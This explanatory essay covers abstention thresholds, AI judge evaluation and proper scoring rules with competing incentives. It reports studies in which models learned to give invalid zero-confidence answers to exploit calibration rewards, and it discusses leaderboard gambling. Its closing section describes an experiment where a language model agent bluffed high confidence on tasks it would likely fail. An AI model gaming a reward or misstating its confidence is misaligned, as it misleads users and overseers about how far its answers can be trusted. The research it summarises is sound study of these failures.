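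In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model started with a median probability of answering of 1.000 on 500 questions that it could mostly answer. Within ten training steps, this fell to 0.008 or less, although 94% to 97% of its answers were still correct when it was forced to respond. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

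To follow any threshold, a model needs training on many thresholds, with the current one stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt produced a model that declined equally often at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to a common training method that generates a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

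Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half decline. Their rewards are −L and 0, so the average is −L/2 and the standard deviation is L/2. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives every wrong response a value of −1 and every refusal a value of +1, whatever L is. The size of the penalty has no effect in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups had only one or two. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, this method in effect replaces every penalty with 1. A developer who sets L = 4.5, so that the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, would then be training it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

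He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But the penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99, so questions with high thresholds could then dominate training. They therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged.

As the threshold t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of a target of 90%.

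The shortfall was much larger on SimpleQA Verified, which was not part of the training data. The model could answer only about 5% of those questions correctly, so it should have declined nearly all of them at most thresholds. Instead, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell an average of 38 percentage points below the target. A version with 30 billion parameters missed by 37 points. With all the benchmarks pooled, the average shortfalls were only about 1 point and 0.1 points for the two models, respectively, because good results on easier questions hid the failure.

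Moon's own attempt to train OLMo 3 was less successful. After training on prompts that stated thresholds (t) of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more. Another version, trained on four thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, answered fewer questions as t rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at t = 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

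### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to have the model answer every question and estimate the probability that each answer is correct. A separate program then withholds answers whose estimated probability is below the threshold t. Raising t can only reduce the number of answers given, and users can change it without retraining the model. Che and colleagues recommend this approach because a model that always answers in training cannot learn to decline every question. They train the model's confidence with a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score.

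Another way to get the model's confidence, which takes less compute, is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The model usually gives "true" too high a probability, so the developer recalibrates that probability on questions with known answers. Moon did this for the 12 checkpoints, using other questions from the same test set, and compared the results with those from the "I abstain" line. The table shows advantages over declining every question, on the scale where declining earns t.

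| | "I abstain" line: share answered | Advantage | External threshold: share answered | Advantage | Best possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 7% | 0.025 | 46% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| t = 0.75 | 9% | 0.008 | 17% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| t = 0.9 | 8% | −0.005 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The last column assumes that the program releases all the correct answers and no others. The external threshold was clearly better than the extra line at t = 0.5, mostly because it answered more questions. The difference at t = 0.75 could be due to chance, and at t = 0.9 neither method did much better than declining every question.

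A better confidence estimate can help more. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to predict whether the original model's answers were correct. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the original model answered an average of 20.2% of questions when using its own recalibrated confidence, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. When using the trained copy's predictions instead, it answered 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. They also trained the model itself with the threshold in the prompt, but the results varied too much between runs for them to tell whether making the penalty depend on the threshold had helped.

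He et al. compared their trained model with one that states a confidence, to which they applied the threshold afterwards. They scored a correct answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t, where t is the threshold, and averaged the scores over thresholds and benchmarks. Applying the threshold afterwards scored higher than the trained model with 4 billion parameters (0.173 against 0.153) but lower with 30 billion (0.146 against 0.188).

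### New kinds of questions

Recalibration can fail when the questions change. Suppose 80% of the answers at a given raw confidence are correct on the calibration questions, so the program treats that confidence as 0.8. If only 60% of such answers are correct on a harder set of questions, the program will still release them at t = 0.75, and on average each one will score 0.15 less than declining.

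Moon calibrated the external threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. At t = 0.75, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than declining everything, and 0.071 below the "I abstain" line. When Moon instead calibrated on PopQA and applied the threshold to TriviaQA, the program declined too often, but it still scored 0.104 above that line at t = 0.5.

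The selector from Terven and colleagues had a similar problem on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It raised the average score from −0.031 to −0.012, but declining every question would have scored 0. Automatic grading errors may explain part of the shortfall, because a person who reviewed 150 responses found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting the grades of the reviewed responses raised the selector's score to −0.004, with a 95% interval that included zero.

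A developer can guard against these failures by recalibrating on questions like those users will ask. This may not take many questions. In Moon's tests of OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the external threshold did worse than declining every question when Moon calibrated it on 100 labelled questions, but better when he used 200. Using all 2,540 improved it only a little more.

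## How should an AI judge be scored when its verdicts pick the winner?

An AI judge's score should be the value a user loses when the judge doesn't pick the best answer. Many AI systems write several answers to a question and use a second model, the judge, to choose the one the user sees. The judge may be a language model instructed to grade answers, or a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Developers also train other models to write answers that such judges score highly.

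Evaluators usually test a judge by pairwise agreement, the share of answer pairs in which the judge and a person prefer the same answer. Like other general scores, it is only a proxy when the evaluator knows what decision the verdicts will be used for. Here the decision is simply to give the user the answer the judge ranks first.

### Four candidates

Suppose four answers are worth 10, 2, 1 and 0 to the user. Judge A swaps the top two. Judge B ranks the best answer first but reverses the order of the other three.

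| | Judge A | Judge B | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, by true value | 2, 10, 1, 0 | 10, 0, 1, 2 | any order |
| Pairs in the right order | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 on average |
| Value of the chosen answer | 2 | 10 | 3.25 on average |
| Selection regret | 8 | 0 | 6.75 on average |

Selection regret is the value of the best candidate minus the value of the chosen one. Judge A gets five of the six pairs right, but its user would do better with a random choice. With more candidates, the mismatch between pairwise accuracy and selection regret can be even larger. Among 16 answers, a judge whose only mistake is to swap the top two gets 119 of 120 pairs right, while one that ranks the best answer first and reverses the rest gets only 15 right.

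Top-1 accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the best answer, solves part of the problem, but it doesn't measure the size of a mistake. If the second answer were worth 9.9 instead of 2, judge A's regret would be only 0.1, but its top-1 accuracy would be the same.

### When the judge selects an answer

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether agreement predicts results. They trained ten reward models on preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine and measured how much of the achievable gain remained when an imperfect judge replaced the gold standard.

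The rank correlation between agreement and the gain kept was 0.75 when the judge selected the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it supplied the reward for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning method. Calibration error was a much worse predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06 respectively. But judges with similar agreement sometimes gave quite different results. Flipped labels are also a fairly artificial source of error, so judges with systematic biases may behave differently.

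A larger study found a stronger link for selection. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark in which a judge mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it, then had each one choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. Scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.87. The link was weaker for individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its own benchmark and best-of-n results, and 0.09 for each of two rival benchmarks.

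A measure that ranks judges well can still give a misleading idea of how useful any one of them is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. To measure the value of the choices, Landesberg used

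recovery = 1 − (judge's average regret / average regret of random choice).

Recovery is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. GPT-5's recovery was 0.21, and it found the best answer 31.6% of the time. Judge A in the example above has a recovery of −0.19.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. If a prompt is hard, all four answers may be poor, and the judge and the reference will both give them low scores. That raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose among the four. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of similar answers were tied.

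In a test with two candidates per choice, asking GPT-5 to compare the answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 0.21 to 0.61. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four candidates and a limited budget, so it is not a general remedy. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation of five judges by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

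The choice of test answers matters as much as the choice of measure. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 0.67, although GPT-5 was no better at telling good answers apart. An evaluator therefore needs to test the judge on answers like those it will compare in use.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were also worse at picking out a verified piece of work when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it appeared with one. Some drop is inevitable, because a judge that is right on 90% of independent pairs would get five in a row right only 59% of the time.

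### Why a perfect ranking can be a poor teacher

Selection depends only on which answer comes first, but training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. The model in training, known as the policy, writes answers, and each update makes some answers more likely and others less. In the simplest model of this process, which Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse,

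push on an answer = its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose the policy writes a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. If one judge gives them rewards of 1 and 0, the push on the good answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another judge gives them 0.51 and 0.50, the push is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. Both judges select the same answer, but the second initially trains the policy a hundred times more slowly.

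Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this in terms of reward variance, the spread of the rewards over the answers that the policy is likely to write. The time the policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower limit tenfold, however accurately the judge ranks answers. By contrast, a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n selection.

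Multiplying every reward by a constant would increase the variance, but developers usually put rewards on a common scale. The more serious problem is a judge that separates answers well in general but hardly distinguishes the ones written by the policy being trained. The same judge may then work well for training one policy and badly for another, and no single agreement score can show this.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. They built one of the reward models used for training to rank every pair correctly but keep its rewards close together. The policy improved much more slowly with it than with reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. After one pass through the data, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of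 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

The negative correlation depends heavily on a judge built to make the point, and the experiment had few judges. High variance isn't enough by itself either. In a second experiment, the judge with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in the true reward, because its rankings were inaccurate.

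### Errors that help training

A judge's mistakes can even speed up training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 0.3, and all the others are worth −1. With correct rewards, the average is −0.44 and the pushes are

best answer: 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014
mediocre answer: 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372.

The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The push on the best answer rises to 0.020, and the push on the mediocre one becomes slightly negative. When the judge is used to select an answer, the same error could mean a loss of 1.8 for the user whenever the best answer is not among the candidates.

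Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long in this simplified setting. They also saw the effect when training a small language model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. Both schemes tended to work when the instructions were about equally easy at the start.

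They then designed a version of agreement that ignores errors unlikely to do harm, such as a wrong ranking in which the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary agreement did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

### What happened in training runs

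Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for both selection and training, and their results are the clearest evidence that the two uses need different measures. The table shows four of these reward models. Before PPO training, the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The selection and training columns come from different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

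| Reward model's origin | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, less accurate | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based judge was the best of the 17 at selection but barely improved the policy in training. With three deliberately bad judges excluded, the published figures give benchmark score a correlation of 0.66 with selection and −0.72 with training. The training correlation is negative because of five high-scoring judges that came from a different model family than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Among the nine well-matched judges, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

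Agreement predicted training results much better in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The study used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. People then cast 12,190 blind votes on the results. Pairwise agreement with human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a judge ranked whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the results, and scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation. Four of the nine trained models did no better with voters than the model they started from.

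This setup favoured agreement as a measure because the judges ranked a fixed set of answers once, before training, so the policy could not drift towards answers that a judge overrated. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the policy kept writing new stories for the judge to compare. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict had higher agreement on a fixed test than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

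With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the direct judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. By the end of the main comparison, the reasoning judge's policy had fallen to 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained reasoning judge. But the ratings came from a larger AI judge that also answered directly, which may have favoured the direct judges' policies. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a limited follow-up with another AI judge was inconclusive.

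*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar failure. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had comparable agreement on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in training with both. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its average performance on tests of science, code and other skills collapsed.

An evaluator can check for this problem by comparing the reward with the truth during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did so on 25,600 answers per run, using an answer key hidden from the judge. Its calibrated judge tracked the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as an ordinary one and never overstated it on average. The closer tracking only partly led to a better policy, because for some questions both judges gave the policy almost no usable signal.

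A judge used for both selection and training needs several scores. *SWE-RM* (2025) evaluates such a judge, which assesses software agents' work, on AUC, calibration error and success at choosing from 32 attempts. In one comparison, two versions of the judge had the same AUC of 0.807 but calibration errors of 0.067 and 0.138.

### Where agreement is enough

Agreement has the practical advantage of being much easier to measure than training results. People label the pairs once, and developers can then test any number of judges on them. Running the benchmark from Malik and colleagues takes about eight minutes for a typical judge with 8 billion parameters. Frick and colleagues measured training results directly, which limited them to nine judges.

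Agreement also identifies very weak judges well. The two judges with the lowest scores among the 17 gave the worst results in selection and training. Even the overall correlation that Landesberg criticises ranked five judges in the same order as recovery did, from GPT-5.2 at 0.69 to Llama 3.3 70B at 0.19. It overstated the value the weaker judges would deliver, but a developer could still have used it to pick the best of the five.

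Agreement tracks regret exactly when the judge always chooses between two answers whose values differ by the same amount, just as accuracy does when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. Agreement can also suffice for deciding which of two models is better on average, since random errors on single answers tend to cancel out over many prompts, though systematic errors do not. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built from, so a developer comparing that model with a rival should use a judge from neither family.

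For selection, a developer can use agreement to discard weak judges, then measure the regret of the rest on sets of answers from the actual system. For training, the developer can replace the second step with a short trial run using the intended policy and have people or an independent judge assess the results.

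## Does a proper score keep a forecaster honest when it has other rewards?

A proper score makes honesty a forecaster's best policy only when the report brings no other rewards, or when the score offsets them. A forecasting service that also sells crop covers has such a reward, because it sells more covers when it reports a higher probability of frost.

### A forecaster who sells crop covers

Suppose a farmers' cooperative pays the service a fixed fee minus a penalty of w = $10,000 times the Brier score of each night's forecast. The service also earns k = $2,000 from sales per unit of reported probability, which is $20 for each percentage point. If it believes the probability of frost is q and reports p,

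expected payoff = fee + kp − w[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

The slope in p is k − 2w(p − q), so the best report is

p = q + k/(2w).

Here k/(2w) is 0.1, so the service reports 0.4 when it believes 0.3. The exaggeration earns $200 in sales and adds $100 to the expected penalty. A larger w reduces the exaggeration but never removes it, because a small enough exaggeration always adds less to the expected penalty than it earns in sales. Readers who know k and w can recover the service's belief by subtracting 0.1 from its report, except when the belief is above 0.9, because the service then always reports 1.

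A single farmer gives the service a different incentive. Suppose the farmer has a cost ratio of 0.2 and buys covers whenever the report is above 0.2, which earns the service B = $100. If the service's belief q is below 0.2, the cheapest way to make the sale is to report just over 0.2. This adds w(0.2 − q)² to the expected penalty, so it pays whenever

0.2 − q < √(B/w) = 0.1.

The service therefore misreports every belief between 0.1 and 0.2 and reports the rest honestly. At a belief of 0.15, the misreport costs it $25 and earns it $100. If the crop is worth $10,000, the farmer spends $2,000 on covers to avoid an expected loss of $1,500, and is $500 worse off on average.

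Raising the stakes reduces both kinds of misreporting, but at different rates:

| Penalty weight w | Exaggeration when sales rise with the report | Beliefs misreported to the single farmer |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| $40,000 | 0.025 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.19 to 0.20 |

Higher stakes are expensive because even honest forecasters incur penalties. With w = $10,000, an honest forecast of 0.2 has a penalty of $400 if there is no frost and $6,400 if there is, or $1,600 on average. A fixed fee can cover the average, but the service needs reserves for nights when the penalty exceeds the fee. If it has none, the fee must cover the largest possible penalty, $10,000, and the cooperative pays an average of $8,400 for each such forecast after penalties.

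The farmer could instead announce a higher threshold. If the farmer promises to buy covers only when the report is above 0.3, the service will report a probability above 0.3 even when it believes the probability is between 0.2 and 0.3. The farmer then buys covers exactly when the service's belief is above 0.2. But this works only if the farmer knows B and w. If the service earns just $25 per sale, it inflates its report only when its belief is above 0.25, and the farmer wrongly leaves the plants uncovered when the belief is between 0.2 and 0.25.

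### Cancelling the expert's interest

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, removes the temptation by subtracting it from the payment:

payment = proper score − expert's gain from the decision taken.

Here a higher score is better, as with the fee minus the penalty. Whenever the farmer buys covers, the cooperative deducts the $100 that the service earns from the sale. The service's total income is then just the proper score, whether or not the farmer buys. At a belief of 0.15, raising the report above 0.2 now costs the service $25 and gains it nothing. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty optimal exactly when it equals a proper score minus what the forecaster gains from the decision.

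The decision maker must know what the expert gains from each decision under each outcome, but the expert doesn't need to know the decision maker's costs or thresholds. The decision maker can promise to deduct whatever the expert gains from the final decision, as long as the expert can check afterwards what that decision was.

An expert may also prefer to stay silent. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks for a rain forecast before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the forecaster thinks the mayor would book the hall without a forecast, an honest forecast of sunshine could only hurt the family. To guarantee a forecast in every case, the mayor has to make the forecaster at least as well off as under the forecaster's preferred decision. It is therefore cheaper to consult experts who have little at stake or who want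 the same decision as the mayor.

If the decision maker knows the expert's interest only roughly, some misreporting remains. Suppose the cooperative knows that the service earns between $75 and $125 from a sale and deducts $100. If the service actually earns $125, it still gains $25 from a sale and overstates beliefs between 0.15 and 0.2. If it earns $75, it loses $25 from a sale and understates beliefs between 0.2 and 0.25. In both cases the error in the deduction is only a quarter of the original gain, but the range of misreported beliefs is still half as wide as with no deduction.

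Boutilier proves general limits of this kind. If the decision maker knows each gain to within an interval of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the decision maker uses, for example, the midpoint of every interval. This also limits the harm, because the remaining misreports change the decision only when the belief is close to a threshold, where the two actions are almost equally good.

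For the same reason, the score needs to be strict only near the threshold. The cooperative could replace the Brier score with one that puts all its weight on cost ratios from 0.15 to 0.25. With the same maximum penalty of $10,000 and no deduction, the service would then misreport only beliefs between 0.16 and 0.2. As with the earlier score for a plausible interval, the drawback is that a service that believes the probability is 0.6 could report 0.9 without extra penalty.

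A developer can make these deductions for rewards it controls, such as a bonus each time a user relies on the model. Interests that nobody has measured are much harder to offset.

### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Developers also mix rewards when they train a language model to give an answer and its confidence in that answer. The model could learn to give wrong answers on purpose with zero confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated, like the model in the example from Kalai and colleagues.

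Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the model states p,

expected reward = q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]
= q² − (p − q)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence p equals the answer's chance q of being correct, and it is then q². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and one that is certain to be wrong earns 0 when given with zero confidence. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that likelihood as its confidence.

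With the log score as the penalty, an honest model's expected reward is

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Under the log version, an answer that is 20% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.322 − 0.179 = −0.30. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0, so the model does better by giving that answer than by trying. An honest attempt is the better choice only when its probability of being correct is above about 0.65.

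Damani and colleagues also work out when a mixed reward is safe. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the penalties for stating confidence q when the answer is right and wrong. For an honest model, the slope of the expected reward is

λ − [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)].

This must never be negative, or a less likely answer could earn more. With the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. With the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough.

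The condition also limits how heavily a developer can weight the Brier penalty. If the penalty counts double, an honest model's expected reward is q − 2q(1 − q) = q(2q − 1). This is negative whenever q is below 1/2, so the model does better by giving up on every question it is more likely to get wrong than right.

He and colleagues show that the Brier version of the reward is twice the average of their abstention score (1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one) over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They show that every smooth reward that makes honesty optimal and never favours a less likely answer is a weighted mixture of abstention scores, apart from constants that may include a bonus for being correct.

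### What models learned from mixed rewards

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. When they rewarded only correctness, the model had an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty reduced the calibration error to 0.03 and barely changed accuracy, which was 62.1%. On six other datasets, the penalty reduced the average calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high.

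They then built a task to test the log penalty. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy fell to 0% while its calibration was perfect. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34.4%. But on HotpotQA, accuracy did not collapse with the log penalty and reached 59.5%.

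Tan and colleagues found partial collapses in more realistic tests. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. Questions are harder when more of the relevant paragraphs are missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
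| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double Brier penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user who looked only at calibration would not notice the drop in accuracy.

On one set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on another the double Brier penalty had hardly any effect, even on hard problems that the model solved only about 32% of the time. An unsafe reward therefore creates an incentive that the model may or may not learn to exploit during training. A log penalty with a much smaller weight, about 0.19, was also harmless in practice, because it makes giving up worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is below about 1.3%.

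Even the safe Brier reward gives a model little incentive to attempt very hard questions. If the model has a 10% chance of being correct, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.1 when the reward is for correctness alone. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also points out that right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the model states zero confidence. It proposes either reducing the weight on the Brier penalty to 1/3 or guaranteeing a gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The lower weight raises the average reward for the honest attempt at 10% from 0.01 to 0.07.

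Training can also fail to make a model honest even when the reward is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over a run of 437 training steps, while its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. One possible reason for the flat confidence is that this kind of training learns only from the confidence values the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, so a model that never states 60% cannot learn that 60% would earn a higher reward.

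### Competing for first place

A contest gives forecasters a different outside reward, the prize for the best score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Suppose the forecaster with the better Brier score on a single event wins. You believe the event has probability q, and your rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, whatever happens. If the event happens, you win if the rival's report is below yours, and if it doesn't, you win if the rival's report is above yours. Reporting p therefore gives

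chance of winning = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If your belief q is above 1/2, your chance of winning keeps rising as you raise your report p to 1. With a belief of 0.6, you win 52% of the time by reporting honestly and 60% of the time by reporting 1, although reporting 1 worsens your expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40. The prize depends only on who is ahead, so losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly.

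A contest over many questions has the same problem if the outcomes are linked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of political questions that depend on who wins an election. In an extreme case, two candidates are equally likely to win, and the result settles every question. Honest forecasters report 0.5 throughout and score 0.25. A forecaster who answers as if one candidate were certain to win scores either 0 or 1, for a worse average of 0.5, but takes first place half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 human forecasting contest, who admitted trying to maximize the chance of winning instead of accuracy.

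Incentives can also change during a contest. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) reports that its author, leading a tournament with a few games to go, submitted more cautious forecasts than the calculated ones to protect the lead. Forecasters in second or third place have a reason to gamble instead. Collecting every forecast before the first game prevents such adjustments, but a forecaster could still gamble from the start.

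Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can be strictly honest. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters,

chance of winning = 1/n + (others' average Brier score − own Brier score)/n.

Each forecaster's chance of winning now falls in proportion to their own Brier score, so the report with the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning. In the single-event example, a forecaster who reports honestly wins 55% of the time, and one who reports 1 wins 47% of the time. When there are several events, the organiser holds a lottery for each one and gives the prize to whoever wins the most.

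This version keeps forecasters honest only if they believe that learning the outcome of one event would not change their forecasts of the others, so it doesn't solve the election problem. Lotteries also add a lot of noise. If one of two forecasters has a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score, they have only a 51% chance of winning each lottery, and the organiser needs about 6,800 events to pick the better forecaster 95% of the time. Comparing average scores directly would take between 100 and 200 events, if scores vary as much as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's sample sizes imply.

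The number of events needed also grows with the number of forecasters. The original analysis required it to grow with the square of that number, but *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that linear growth is enough.

An organiser with money to give out can avoid both problems by paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores, as Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) propose in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. A forecaster can't influence the others' average, so honesty still gives them the highest expected payment.

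### Leaderboards

First place on a public leaderboard can bring a developer customers and investment. The incentive to gamble on bold forecasts is strongest when honest entries are nearly tied. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast 104 football matches. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, and none of the 21 pairwise differences was statistically significant. A bold but inaccurate entry could easily finish first in such a field.

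A developer who can enter several models has an even safer strategy. In the election example, the developer could have a different model bet on each candidate, and one of those models would be certain to beat every honest forecaster. Organisers can limit this by restricting the number of entries per developer and counting every entry.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new starting date for each, so that no single event dominates the results. A forecaster who gambles on a fair coin toss in each of four periods has a 1 in 16 chance of finishing first in all of them.

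Leaderboards also overstate the best scores even when every entry is honest, because the top-ranked model has usually been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes adjusting scores for this effect and grouping models into tiers when their ranks are uncertain. Tiers could also weaken the incentive to gamble, since a tiny lead would no longer give a model its own rank.

### Have AI systems shaded their reports?

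AI models have given dishonest forecasts in experiments that gave them a reason to, but there is no clear evidence that they do so to climb forecasting leaderboards. To climb one by betting on an election result, a model would have to apply the same assumption about the result to every related question. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make such bets, partly because their forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent.

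*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. A user can do a task themselves or pay an AI agent a fee to try it, and the agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The agent first states high or low confidence. Over two rounds, it must weigh the fee for the current task against the risk of losing the user's trust.

Arghal and colleagues prove that consistent honesty cannot be stable in this game. If users expected every agent to be honest, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so an agent could bluff without harming its reputation.

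They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true probability of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. Since the model knew the probabilities, poor calibration cannot explain the false claims. But it bluffed less than would have been most profitable, apparently because it underestimated how much the user trusted it.

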